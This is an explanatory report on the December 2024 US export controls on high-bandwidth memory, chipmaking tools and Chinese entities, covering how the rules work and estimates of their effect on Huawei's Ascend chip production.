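# The December 2024 US Export Controls on Memory, Chipmaking Tools and Chinese Chip Firms

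## What the United States controlled before December 2024, and what the package added

On December 2, 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces US export rules, issued two linked rules meant to slow China's production of advanced chips. The larger one created a separate license requirement for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that feed data to AI processors. It also expanded controls on chipmaking machines and software and extended US jurisdiction to many machines made abroad. The companion rule added 140 entities, most of them in China, to the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties that may receive items under US jurisdiction only with a license.

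In its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), BIS gave the package two objectives: slowing China's development of advanced AI with military potential, and impairing China's development of its own chip industry. The package could achieve the first without the second, because a shortage of memory or processors could set Chinese AI back for some years while Chinese toolmakers and chip factories grew stronger under the controls. BIS tied both objectives to military power. The larger rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), cited Chinese state media that had called chips the "main battlefield" of Military-Civil Fusion, China's strategy of removing the barriers between civilian research and the defense industry.

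### How an export control works

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern exports of civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology. Dual-use items have both civilian and military uses. BIS can regulate an export only if the item is "subject to the EAR". This category includes anything located in the United States and anything of US origin, wherever it is. A foreign-made item normally falls outside the EAR unless it contains enough US content or its production relies enough on US technology.

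Items of particular concern carry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a code that shows which controls apply. In the code 3B001, the 3 stands for electronics and the B for production and test equipment. Other codes have an A for finished goods and components, a D for software or an E for technology, which here means know-how such as blueprints and process instructions. Letters after the number narrow the class further, as in 3B001.c, which covers etching machines. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the code, the destination, the recipient and the use.

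Suppose a company in California wants to sell a 3B001.c etching machine to a chip factory in Shanghai. It needs a license, because machines of this class require one for every country in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, and China is in that group. (Hong Kong counts as part of China, and BIS extended the chip controls to Macau in January 2023 because goods might pass through it to the mainland.) The company first looks for a license exception, which allows it to ship without an individual license if stated conditions are met. If none fits, it applies to BIS, and the outcome depends largely on the review policy. BIS set the policy for factories in China that make advanced chips in October 2022, as it explained in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*. Applications to supply a Chinese-owned factory face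 a presumption of denial, under which BIS refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve, while those to supply a multinational's factory get a case-by-case review.

BIS can therefore loosen or tighten a control without changing the list of controlled goods. It loosened one in January 2026, when *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain AI chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still needed a license for those chips.

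The Entity List restricts sales to particular buyers. A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decides which foreign companies, institutes and people go on it. Suppliers to a listed company may then need a license even for ordinary goods that they could sell to an unlisted company without one. The list applies only to items under BIS's jurisdiction. If a Japanese machine is not subject to the EAR, US export law does not stop its maker from selling it to a listed Chinese factory.

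Two legal rules extend BIS's jurisdiction to foreign-made goods. One is the de minimis threshold, which makes a foreign-made item subject to the EAR if controlled US content exceeds a set share of its value. That share is usually 25%, or 10% for a few destinations under the heaviest sanctions. For example, a $10 million machine that a European company builds and sells to China exceeds the 25% threshold if it contains $3 million of controlled US parts, but not if it contains $2 million. BIS can also set the threshold at zero for a particular class of goods, so that a single US component is enough to make an item subject to the EAR.

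The other device is the foreign direct product rule, which depends on how an item is made. A chip from a factory in Taiwan may contain no US parts and still be subject to the EAR because the factory used American machines or technology. Without limits, this approach would cover a large part of the world's electronics, so BIS writes separate foreign direct product rules, each of which applies only to defined products and to particular destinations, buyers or uses.

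### How a factory makes a chip, and which chips count as advanced

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips on thin disks of silicon called wafers, one layer at a time. A deposition machine coats the wafer with a thin film. A lithography machine then shines light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, which, once developed, protects some parts of the film and leaves others bare. An etching machine removes the bare parts. Other machines implant charged atoms to change how the silicon conducts, heat the wafer to repair its crystal structure, or clean off residue. Between steps, inspection and measurement tools detect defects and check that each new layer lines up with the one below. The fab repeats this cycle many times, through hundreds of steps. Finally, the wafer is tested and cut into chips, and packaging connects the chips to other components. In AI processors, packaging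 also joins the memory stacks to the processor.

An advanced production line needs all of these machines, so missing one type can hold up a fab that has all the others. The tools BIS newly controlled in December 2024 therefore cover the whole process: deposition, lithography, etching, ion implantation, annealing (the heating step), measurement and inspection, and cleaning.

The EAR distinguish between logic, DRAM and NAND chips. Logic chips, such as phone and AI processors, carry out computations. DRAM is working memory, which holds data that a processor is using and loses it when the power goes off. HBM consists of stacked DRAM chips. NAND is storage memory, as in phones and solid-state drives, and keeps its contents without power.

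A chip counts as "advanced-node" if it meets the technical limits for its kind. A logic chip qualifies if it has non-planar transistors, whose current runs through a raised structure that the switching gate can surround on several sides, or if it is made with a 16/14-nanometer or finer process. (These process names now mainly label generations of technology, though they once referred to a physical length on the chip.) A NAND chip qualifies if it has at least 128 layers of memory cells. For DRAM, the limit was originally a half-pitch (roughly half the spacing between neighboring lines on the chip) of 18 nanometers or less. In December 2024, BIS replaced this with limits on cell area and memory density.

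The definition matters because many of the controls depend on what a fab makes, not just on what equipment it is buying. Since October 2022, a supplier has needed a license to send any item subject to the EAR, even an ordinary pump, to a fab in China for making chips past these limits. Sending the same pump to a fab that makes only 28-nanometer logic chips with flat transistors doesn't require a license under this rule. Exporters therefore have to know what their customers produce, and a customer making chips past the limits has a reason to misdescribe its production.

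### What BIS controlled in 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) released the first large package on October 7, 2022. It created three ECCNs: 3A090 for high-performance chips, 4A090 for computers that contain them, and 3B090 for selected chipmaking tools. BIS also added license requirements for goods going to Chinese supercomputers, to advanced fabs and to companies developing chipmaking tools in China. Two new foreign direct product rules covered chips and supercomputer parts made abroad, and BIS widened an existing rule for 28 Chinese entities already on the Entity List.

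The package also required "US persons", a term that includes American citizens, permanent residents and companies, to get a license before supporting production at an advanced Chinese fab. This applied even if the equipment was foreign-made and outside the EAR, so an American engineer could not keep servicing it without a license.

Many of the companies and trade groups that commented on the 2022 rule objected that the United States had acted alone. They argued that if foreign competitors could still sell comparable tools, China would lose little and American toolmakers would lose sales. Some predicted that foreign manufacturers would "design out" American parts to escape US jurisdiction, weakening the controls every year. In its next rule on tools, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), BIS replied that it was still seeking agreement among allies but that the security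 concern was too urgent to wait for it. BIS also said it had softened its review policies for goods that China could easily replace. Another commenter instead warned that Chinese fabs might resell whole production lines to military manufacturers. BIS replied that such transfers already needed authorization. It also pointed to the staff that toolmakers usually keep at the customer's site, who are a safeguard only while they remain there.

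The 2023 tool rule took effect on November 17 of that year. It covered more types of machine, folded 3B090 into the older codes 3B001 and 3B002, and extended the license requirement from China and Macau to all of Country Group D:5. It added a definition of "advanced-node integrated circuit". It also set the de minimis threshold at zero for one class of lithography machine, an early use of a method that the December 2024 package relied on much more.

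A separate rule issued the same day covered the chips themselves. BIS had found that certain chips below the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones, according to *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS changed the technical limits to include these chips and required licenses for exports to more countries to stop buyers from routing the chips through third parties.

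By late 2024 BIS considered these controls effective but incomplete. The most important gap concerned foreign-made tools. BIS reported in the December rule that Chinese companies of concern had kept buying machines built outside the United States, even though those machines depended on US technology or contained chips that no one could have made without it. An American company might thus be barred from shipping a machine while a foreign company could ship a close equivalent from Asia or Europe. The commenters of 2022 had warned of much the same problem and saw it as a reason to wait for allies, but BIS took it as a reason to extend its own controls further abroad.

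Memory was another gap. Chinese-designed AI chips relied on imported HBM, but BIS did not control HBM sold separately from a processor. The half-pitch limit for DRAM had also become outdated, because a fab could pack in more memory by using more compact cells or stacking chips. Neither method required finer lines, so the fab could stay outside the definition of an advanced fab.

In comments on the earlier rules, exporters had asked the government to name the advanced fabs, since a supplier cannot always tell what happens inside a customer's building. BIS presented the Entity List additions partly as an answer to this request, but insisted that suppliers still had to make their own checks on companies it had not named.

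### The December 2024 package

BIS made both rules effective on December 2, 2024, the day it released them, and published them in the Federal Register three days later. It gave exporters until December 31 to comply with most of the new controls.

| Rule | Main parts | Compliance from |
|---|---|---|
| Interim final rule | License requirement for HBM, under the new code 3A090.c | December 31, 2024 |
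| | Controls on 24 types of chipmaking tool and three types of software | December 31, 2024 |
| | Two foreign direct product rules for chipmaking tools, with matching zero de minimis thresholds | December 31, 2024 |
| | New limits for advanced-node DRAM | December 31, 2024 |
| | Two license exceptions: one for some HBM, one for certain fabs that do not make advanced-node chips | Available from December 2, 2024 |
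| | Eight new "red flags", or warning signs that an exporter must resolve before shipping | December 2, 2024 |
| | Clarification that a software key has the same control status as the product it unlocks | December 2, 2024 |
| Entity List rule | 140 entities added and 14 existing entries changed | December 2, 2024; December 31 for foreign-made tools under the new Footnote 5 rules |
| | Three companies removed from the Validated End-User program, which lets approved buyers receive certain goods without individual licenses | December 2, 2024 |

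The two rules depend on each other. The Entity List rule applies a designation called Footnote 5 to nine of the new entries and seven of the changed ones, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). Under the interim final rule, Footnote 5 extends the license requirement for those 16 entries to many tools made outside the United States.

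BIS leaves much of the enforcement to sellers, as the red flags show. One is a fab that supposedly makes only older chips but orders a machine designed for advanced ones. Another is an order from a distributor with no factory for a machine that the supplier would normally customize and install for the final user. A third is a new customer whose managers or lead engineers overlap with those of a listed company. None of these facts proves a violation, but they make it harder for a supplier to plead ignorance afterwards, because "knowledge" under the EAR includes having reason to know.

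In December 2024, a supplier could still ship HBM to an unlisted Chinese buyer without the new license, although the rule was already public. BIS also allowed for goods in transit. According to its December 9 slides, *Revisions/Additions to: Advanced Computing & SME Rule* (2024), shipments aboard a carrier on January 6, 2025 could go ahead if they arrived by February 3. This allowance did not cover shipments for the Footnote 5 entities.

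### Legal status in December 2026

An interim final rule binds exporters immediately, while the agency is still taking comments on it. In principle, BIS later reads the comments and issues a final version, but it has built the chip controls by adding new interim rules to old ones. When it issued the December 2024 package, it was still working through comments on the two October 2023 rules and the April 2024 corrections.

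BIS issued the Entity List rule as a final rule. It does not appear to have finalized the interim rule in the two years since, but that rule remains in force with amendments. BIS made the first amendments on January 16, 2025, in its due-diligence rule, which changed and clarified parts of the December text and extended the comment deadline from January 31 to March 14, 2025.

The latest large change to the chip controls came on November 19, 2026 with the interim rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It restricts exports to overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS never enforced. BIS's summary of the rule mentions no change to the December 2024 controls on tools or memory. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues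 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), notes that the new data-center control covers the chips in 3A090 but leaves out 3A090.c, the memory entry. That entry was therefore still in the regulations. The firm also reports that BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, the rule that brings foreign-made HBM under US law.

In 2024 BIS issued or extended temporary general licenses, which work like license exceptions with an end date. They allow certain manufacturing work in China to continue while companies from the United States and allied countries find other suppliers or apply for individual licenses. According to BIS's slides, the licenses for HBM and for the newly controlled tools expire on December 31, 2026.

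The reach of the Entity List is also unsettled. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to unlisted companies at least half owned by listed ones, which would have closed an obvious way around the 140 additions. BIS suspended that rule for a year in November 2025, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until January 10, 2027. Until then, a subsidiary of a listed Chinese chip company is not subject to the Entity List's license requirement merely because of who owns it.

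## How the rules define and control high-bandwidth memory

AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* explains that manufacturers make HBM and AI processors separately and join them in a later packaging step. This allowed BIS to restrict HBM separately from the processors.

### What HBM is and why AI processors need it

To build an HBM stack, the manufacturer etches narrow holes into wafers of DRAM chips, fills them with metal and thins each wafer from the back until the metal shows. It then stacks the bare chips, or dies, and the metal columns, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), carry power and data between the layers. A logic chip at the bottom, the base die, connects the stack to the processor. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes a Micron stack with twelve DRAM dies of 24 gigabits (Gb) each on a base die. Together they hold 288 Gb, or 36 gigabytes (GB).

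HBM is fast mostly because it has so many connections. A GDDR6 chip, used on many gaming graphics cards, has 32 data lines that can each carry 16 gigabits a second, for a total of 64 gigabytes a second. HBM3, which the standards body JEDEC published in 2022, runs each line at only 6.4 gigabits a second, but a stack has 1,024 lines, so it delivers about 819 gigabytes a second. An ordinary circuit board has no room for that many wires, so the stack has to sit right beside the processor, usually on a shared slab of silicon.

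A processor can calculate only with data that has reached it. If a language model's parameters fill 70 gigabytes, the processor has to read nearly all of them to produce each new word fragment for a single user. Five HBM3 stacks can supply them in 17 milliseconds, which limits output to about 58 fragments a second. Twelve GDDR6 chips need 91 milliseconds, so the same processor would produce 11 fragments a second and spend most of its time waiting for data. An operator can use each reading to serve many users at once, but every conversation also takes up memory of its own.

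The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by arguing that a processor can't reach its full capability unless memory keeps pace with it. The Bureau also noted that almost all advanced chips for AI data centers contain HBM.

### The limit in 3A090.c

BIS put the memory into ECCN 3A090, whose paragraphs a and b already covered AI processors. The new paragraph, 3A090.c, covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" greater than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. The formula is:

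Memory bandwidth density = bandwidth (GB/s) ÷ area of the stack or package (mm²)

An HBM stack covers very roughly 100 square millimeters, but the area varies by manufacturer and generation. The table therefore gives each stack's bandwidth density at 100 square millimeters, and the areas at which that density would fall to the legal limits of 2 GB/s per mm² for the control and 3.3 GB/s per mm² for the license exception. The HBM4 figures come from All About Circuits.

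| Generation | Data lines and speed of each | Bandwidth | Density at 100 mm² | Area at which density is 2 | Area at which density is 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 1,024 at 2 Gb/s | 256 GB/s | 2.6 | 128 mm² | 78 mm² |
| HBM2E | 1,024 at 3.6 Gb/s | 461 GB/s | 4.6 | 230 mm² | 140 mm² |
| HBM3 | 1,024 at 6.4 Gb/s | 819 GB/s | 8.2 | 410 mm² | 248 mm² |
| HBM4 | 2,048 at 8 Gb/s | 2,048 GB/s | 20.5 | 1,024 mm² | 621 mm² |

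An HBM3 stack would need about four times its normal area to escape the control. Only early HBM2 comes close to the limit, and BIS stated in December 2024 that every HBM stack then in production exceeded it. Ordinary memory is far below the limit. For example, a GDDR6 chip delivers 64 gigabytes a second from a package of about 168 square millimeters, a density of 0.4 gigabytes per second per square millimeter.

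A limit on bandwidth alone would have been easy to get around. If BIS had set it at 400 gigabytes a second per stack, a manufacturer could have legally replaced one HBM3 stack with three smaller ones of 273 gigabytes a second each and fed the processor just as fast. BIS expected that using more and smaller stacks would add little to the cost. A density limit prevents this workaround because a smaller stack has less area as well as less bandwidth. A stack that supplies 273 gigabytes a second from 33 square millimeters still has a density of about 8.2 gigabytes a second per square millimeter.

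Sellers can also manipulate the area, though less easily. If a stack comes in a package, the seller divides by the area of the package, so a larger package lowers the density. To escape the controls, an HBM3 package would have to measure at least 20 by 20 millimeters, which is awkward for a part that has to sit right next to a processor. For the slowest HBM2, 128 square millimeters would be enough on a literal reading of the formula.

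### HBM attached to other chips

3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold as memory. It excludes a package that combines HBM with a logic chip if the package's dominant function is processing, according to the full text of the entry, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reprinted in a February 2025 correction. Whether such a package needs a license depends on its processor, under 3A090.a or 3A090.b. BIS considered this sufficient because powerful AI chips are controlled anyway.

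The rules are weakest for a package that combines plenty of memory with a modest processor. BIS measures processors by "total processing performance", which combines the number of operations per second with the length of the numbers they use. A chip that scores below 1,600 is outside both processor paragraphs, however much HBM is packaged with it. BIS also gave no numerical test for "dominant function". If a buyer can remove and reuse the stacks, the package becomes a way to ship HBM outside the controls. AI Frontiers reports that in the year after the rule, Chinese companies continued to acquire HBM through loopholes.

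In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) somewhat tightened the treatment of such packages. Chip foundries and packaging companies now have to presume that any logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometer or finer process is a controlled AI processor. One way to rebut this presumption is to attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The attestation has to come from a foundry that itself packages the chip outside China, or from a packaging company on an approved list. BIS scheduled the limit to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, but only for packages without HBM.

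HBM can also enter China inside a powerful AI chip if BIS licenses the chip. A January 2026 policy opened case-by-case review for some of these chips, but only those with a "total DRAM bandwidth" of less than 6,500 gigabytes a second (Federal Register, 2026). Seven HBM3 stacks at full speed provide about 5,700 gigabytes a second, and eight go just over the limit. A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of getting a license for the finished chip than for the same memory stacks sold separately.

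Permanently fixing HBM to a logic chip does not take it out of 3A090.c if the chip serves as the HBM's control interface and contains the circuits for sending and receiving signals. Without this provision, a seller might have argued that the base die already made every stack a combination of memory and logic, and so put it outside 3A090.c.

DRAM above the density limit counts as HBM whatever the product is called, even if it does not follow JEDEC's standards. Otherwise, a manufacturer could have avoided the controls by changing the number of data lines or the layout of the contacts and selling the result under another name.

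### How HBM made in South Korea falls under US law

Most HBM comes from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung. The 2022 foreign direct product rule for advanced computing makes their memory subject to the EAR. BIS could use this existing rule because 3A090.c is part of the same entry as the AI processors.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) divides each such rule into the technology or software used, the plant, the resulting product and the destination. Suppose SK Hynix wants to ship HBM3 from South Korea to a chip designer in Shenzhen. The memory meets the product condition because its density is above 2, and China meets the destination condition. The rule then applies if the memory is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant with a major component that is such a product.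 A single American-designed machine on the production line can be enough. When BIS explained its new rules on tools, it wrote that such machines are so common that one can presume at least one of them helped make any given chip.

SK Hynix therefore needs a US license for the shipment. BIS exempted 33 allied countries from much of the control on foreign-made tools, but it gave allied countries no exemption from the HBM control. The 33 include Japan but not South Korea, and a shipment of HBM from Japan to China still needs a license.

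The license requirement covers every shipment of 3A090.c memory to China, Macau or another country in Group D:5, whoever the buyer is. It also covers software and technology for developing or producing this memory. In other countries, the requirement depends on who owns the recipient. For example, a Malaysian company can receive HBM at its plant in Malaysia without a license under this control, but a Chinese-owned plant there cannot if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, who owns it.

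For shipments to China, BIS set two opposite review policies:

- **Presumption of approval** if the recipient neither has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country nor belongs to a parent company that does. A South Korean company's own packaging plant in China is an example.
- **Presumption of denial** for all other applications, which includes those to supply Chinese companies.

BIS wanted foreign companies to be able to keep using their own plants in China, and the temporary general license for HBM serves that purpose. Chinese competitors, even those in the same city, can expect BIS to refuse them a license for the same HBM stack.

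### License Exception HBM

Exporters may not need to apply for a license to ship slower memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* allows shipments of HBM with a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per mm², under a long list of conditions. At an area of 100 square millimeters, basic HBM2 is below this limit and all later generations exceed it.

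Small differences in size matter close to the limit of 3.3, so an exporter has to work from the dimensions of its own product. A faster version of HBM2, at 307 gigabytes a second, qualifies only if it covers more than 93 square millimeters. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* said that 3.3 did not sound very high, but that the stack areas used in the calculation were unknown.

A Chinese company that has designed a networking chip with HBM2, for example, must buy the memory directly from the exporter, and no other rule may bar it from receiving the goods. The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or in Country Group A:5, a group of close US partners that includes South Korea and Japan, and must not have a parent company in Macau or a D:5 country. It must ship the stacks straight to the site that will package them with the chip. Distributors are excluded,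 and the only middlemen allowed are freight and customs agents hired by the packaging site. That site cannot be a facility in China that also produces advanced-node chips.

Where the finished product goes next depends on who owns the packaging site. If the site belongs to a company from the United States, Group A:5 or Group A:6 (which includes Taiwan and Singapore), without a parent in Macau or a D:5 country, it can send the product to the designer. It has to confirm this in writing to the producer of the chips. Any other site, including every Chinese-owned one, has to return the finished products to the exporter, who counts the memory stacks inside before sending the products to the designer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024) describes the return to the exporter as a way to confirm that nobody has diverted the memory to an unauthorized user.

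A gap of more than 1% between the HBM stacks sent out and those in the returned products is a red flag. If the exporter sends out 10,000 stacks, getting 9,920 back leaves a gap of 0.8%, while getting 9,880 back leaves a gap of 1.2% and raises the flag. The exporter must resolve a red flag before releasing the finished products or sending more HBM to that designer or packaging site. If it cannot, it must report to BIS within 60 days of discovering the gap. The report lists the shipment date, the quantities sent and returned, the companies involved, the end use, and what the exporter has done or plans to do to resolve the discrepancy.

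The margin presumably allows for stacks that break during packaging, although the exception also requires the exporter to confirm that the two numbers match. The margin is generous on a large order, since 10,000 of a million stacks could disappear without triggering a report. BIS expected about ten notifications a year under the exception.

The exception is of little use for building AI accelerators, because the finished product generally has to stay below the thresholds for controlled AI processors. A trusted packaging site can exceed those thresholds only if a temporary general license allows it. A Chinese designer can use the exception to get older memory for a less powerful chip, provided that someone else keeps track of the memory stacks.

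### When a DRAM factory counts as advanced

BIS also tries to stop China from making its own HBM by restricting supplies to advanced fabs. The definition of advanced-node DRAM used in these restrictions differs from 3A090.c because it is based on how much data a chip can hold in a given area, not how fast the data can move.

| Exporters had to apply the test from | A DRAM chip is advanced-node if it has |
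|---|---|
| October 2022 | a half-pitch of 18 nanometers or less |
| December 31, 2024 | a cell area below 0.0019 µm², or a density above 0.288 Gb/mm² |
| January 31, 2025 | a cell area below 0.0026 µm², or a density above 0.20 Gb/mm², or more than 3,000 TSVs per die |

The cell area is the spacing of the word lines multiplied by the spacing of the bit lines, the two sets of wires that cross at each memory cell. The old half-pitch test did not capture HBM because stacking chips adds memory without making the lines finer.

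BIS took the December figures from an industry forecast, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems. In the roadmap, an 18-nanometer half-pitch corresponds to a cell area of 0.00194 µm² and a density of 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter. A standard DRAM cell has the area of six squares whose sides equal the half-pitch (6 × 0.018² = 0.00194). If such cells covered an entire die, each square millimeter would hold about 0.51 gigabits. The roadmap's density is lower because the circuits around the cells also take up space.

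HBM easily exceeds the December density limit. The 36-gigabyte Micron stack, for example, holds 288 gigabits, so at 100 square millimeters its density is 2.9 gigabits per square millimeter, ten times the limit. It would have to cover 1,000 square millimeters to stay within the limit.

Stacking can push even old technology over the density limit. An 8-gigabit die that covers 100 square millimeters has a density of only 0.08 gigabits per square millimeter. A stack of four reaches 0.32, because the capacity quadruples while the footprint stays the same. Under the December test, a factory producing these stacks counted as advanced even if its dies had not improved.

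The December text set the density limit in gigabits per square millimeter, but a note mistakenly required exporters to measure capacity in gigabytes, which made the result eight times too small. Read literally, the note gave a 16-gigabyte stack of 100 square millimeters a density of 0.16, which is under the limit of 0.288, instead of the correct 1.28. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security changed "gigabytes" to "gigabits" and added that the density of a single die is calculated using the die's area.

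The same amendment also changed the limits, because BIS had found that the roadmap described a theoretical model and that DRAM in production at the 18-nanometer level had larger cells and a lower density. For example, an 8-gigabit die of 35 square millimeters has a density of 0.23 gigabits per square millimeter, which is below the December limit but above the new one.

BIS added the limit on through-silicon vias (TSVs) to make sure the definition covered all the DRAM it was meant to. For example, the limit covers a factory that makes dies for HBM but leaves the stacking to someone else. A single die may have large cells and a low density, but thousands of these vertical connections show that it is meant for HBM.

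In December, BIS said it did not intend the new test to change the effect of the existing controls on factories. In January, it acknowledged that the revised limits would cover DRAM factories that the December definition had missed. The December version applied to exporters for one month.

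## What the memory control did to Chinese AI chip production

BIS controlled HBM on the premise that Chinese AI chips depended on imports of it, which was true in 2024. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron dominated the world market. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, reported that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, got its HBM from these three companies, most notably Samsung. According to the research group Epoch AI, a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, found South Korean memory inside.

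China had no good substitute for the restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM). AI Frontiers reported that China's largest DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), was still making second-generation HBM in early 2026. South Korean companies had first produced comparable stacks in 2016.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Samsung sold HBM to Chinese customers because it had failed to get its memory into Western AI chips, and that those customers passed the memory on to Huawei. By its count, Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the 13 million foreign HBM stacks that China had obtained by September 2025, or 88%.

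### The stockpile

Most of those stacks arrived before exporters had to comply with the control. US officials had been signaling it for nine months, and the rule then gave exporters four more weeks. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in those four weeks. A 910C uses eight stacks, so this was enough for 875,000 chips before any production losses. They expected Huawei to make 805,000 Ascends of all types in all of 2025.

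The total of 13 million stacks is based on SemiAnalysis's own data. AI Frontiers gave the same total in February 2026, with 6 million bought before the announcement and 7 million after it, but attributed all of them to Samsung. Epoch AI also starts from 13 million. The three figures probably come from a single count, so their agreement is weak evidence that the count is right.

The simplest estimate of what the stockpile was worth in chips is a division:

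13,000,000 stacks ÷ 8 stacks per chip = 1,625,000 Ascend 910Cs

This is the figure of 1.6 million that Patel and colleagues give. It assumes that Huawei got every stack, used them all in 910Cs and spoiled none. Epoch AI, in a model from 2026, drops these assumptions to work out how much memory Huawei had left at the start of that year:

1. Huawei received 80% of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks.
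2. In late 2024 and 2025 it made about 300,000 of the older 910B, with four stacks each, and 610,000 of the 910C, with eight. These chips contain about 6.1 million stacks.
3. Only 80% of chips survived packaging, so making them used up 7.6 million stacks.
4. The remaining 2.8 million stacks, with the same losses, were enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

### Supply after the deadline

Foreign HBM kept reaching China in 2025 and 2026, but nobody has measured the amounts well. Epoch AI made an estimate that it calls highly speculative. It treated unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory as sales of restricted HBM and assumed a price of $15 per gigabyte. By this estimate, the 2025 supply saved Huawei enough stockpiled HBM for about 150,000 chips, which raises the number of 910Cs it could still make in 2026 from 280,000 to 430,000. The 2026 supply was enough for another 80,000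 chips of a newer type.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that the channel they had exposed had closed, but said there could be others. By June 2026, Wang, Xie and Patel thought that some Chinese companies were still obtaining HBM3 (*China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, also for SemiAnalysis, 2026). The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* reported in November 2026 that the trade continued. Stan (2026) reported in *HBM smuggling* that Huawei was by then telling some clients to find their own HBM, which suggests that Huawei's supplies were not secure.

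### How many chips Huawei could make

Patel and colleagues argued that a shortage of HBM was already limiting Huawei's output in 2025. They calculated that Huawei would have made 1,175,000 Ascend chips that year, instead of 805,000, if it had had enough memory for every available processor die. Epoch AI's later estimates cast some doubt on this, because they imply that Huawei ended 2025 with enough memory for 430,000 more 910Cs, which would have covered the whole shortfall of 370,000. Huawei may have been saving memory for 2026, or something else, such as packaging, may have slowed production.

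The case that HBM was the limit on production is stronger for 2026, when the stockpile was running out. The estimates for that year differ mainly in which memory they count.

| Estimate | Date | Memory counted | Output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 2 million stacks from CXMT | 250,000–300,000 Ascend 910Cs |
| AI Frontiers | February 2026 | 7 million stacks from all Chinese makers | About 600,000 AI chips from all Chinese designers |
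| Epoch AI, domestic HBM | 2026 | CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC | 240,000 Ascend 950DTs |
| Epoch AI, all memory | 2026 | Domestic HBM, stockpile, smuggled HBM and slower memory | 1.5 million Ascends |

AI Frontiers refers to 7 million "dies", but its result makes sense only if these are complete stacks. At eight stacks per chip, 7 million stacks are enough for 875,000 chips, of which 70%, or 612,500, would work. If the 7 million were single dies in stacks of eight, the result would be about 77,000 working chips.

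The 240,000 domestic chips in Epoch AI's estimate would need far less memory. Each 950DT has four HBM stacks, so they would contain just under a million stacks in total. Epoch AI starts from SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT devotes to HBM, but it treats each year's figure as the rate reached in December and allows five months to turn a wafer into a finished chip. These adjustments cut its 2026 estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been, because production is growing so fast that assumptions about timing matter as much as the number of wafers.

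Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million chips matches what Huawei reportedly expected to ship, and it is nearly double Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 for 2025. Half of the 1.5 million are the Ascend 950PR, which probably has no HBM. The other 750,000 are 430,000 910Cs from the stockpile, 240,000 950DTs with Chinese memory and 80,000 with smuggled memory. Huawei's output of chips with HBM therefore fell slightly, and all of the growth came from a chip designed to work without HBM, so the higher total doesn't show that the control failed.

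Huawei calls the 950PR's memory its own design. Epoch AI infers from its speed, and from a picture in which it sits too far from the processor to be HBM, that it is closer to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones. It delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, half as much as the 910C's HBM. Huawei limits the effect of the slower memory by using the 950PR for prefill, the stage in which a language model processes the whole prompt at once. Prefill does many calculations with each piece of data it reads, so slow memory slows it less than it slows the next stage, when the model writes its answer. Huawei reserves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which has the same processor dies with faster memory.

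BIS was right that the most capable AI chips need HBM, but China could still build a useful AI chip without it. Patel and colleagues considered slower memory in 2025 but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models and large-scale use. They also predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascend chips in 2026.

### Whether something else was the limit

A much lower estimate, that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascends, circulated in 2025. Patel and colleagues rejected it because they saw no shortage of processor dies. They expected SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to have capacity for about 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of that year, and the Ascend production they forecast needed at most 20,000. Huawei had also obtained more than 2.9 million dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, in violation of US export controls, which is partly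 why memory could become the main limit on production. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without those dies.

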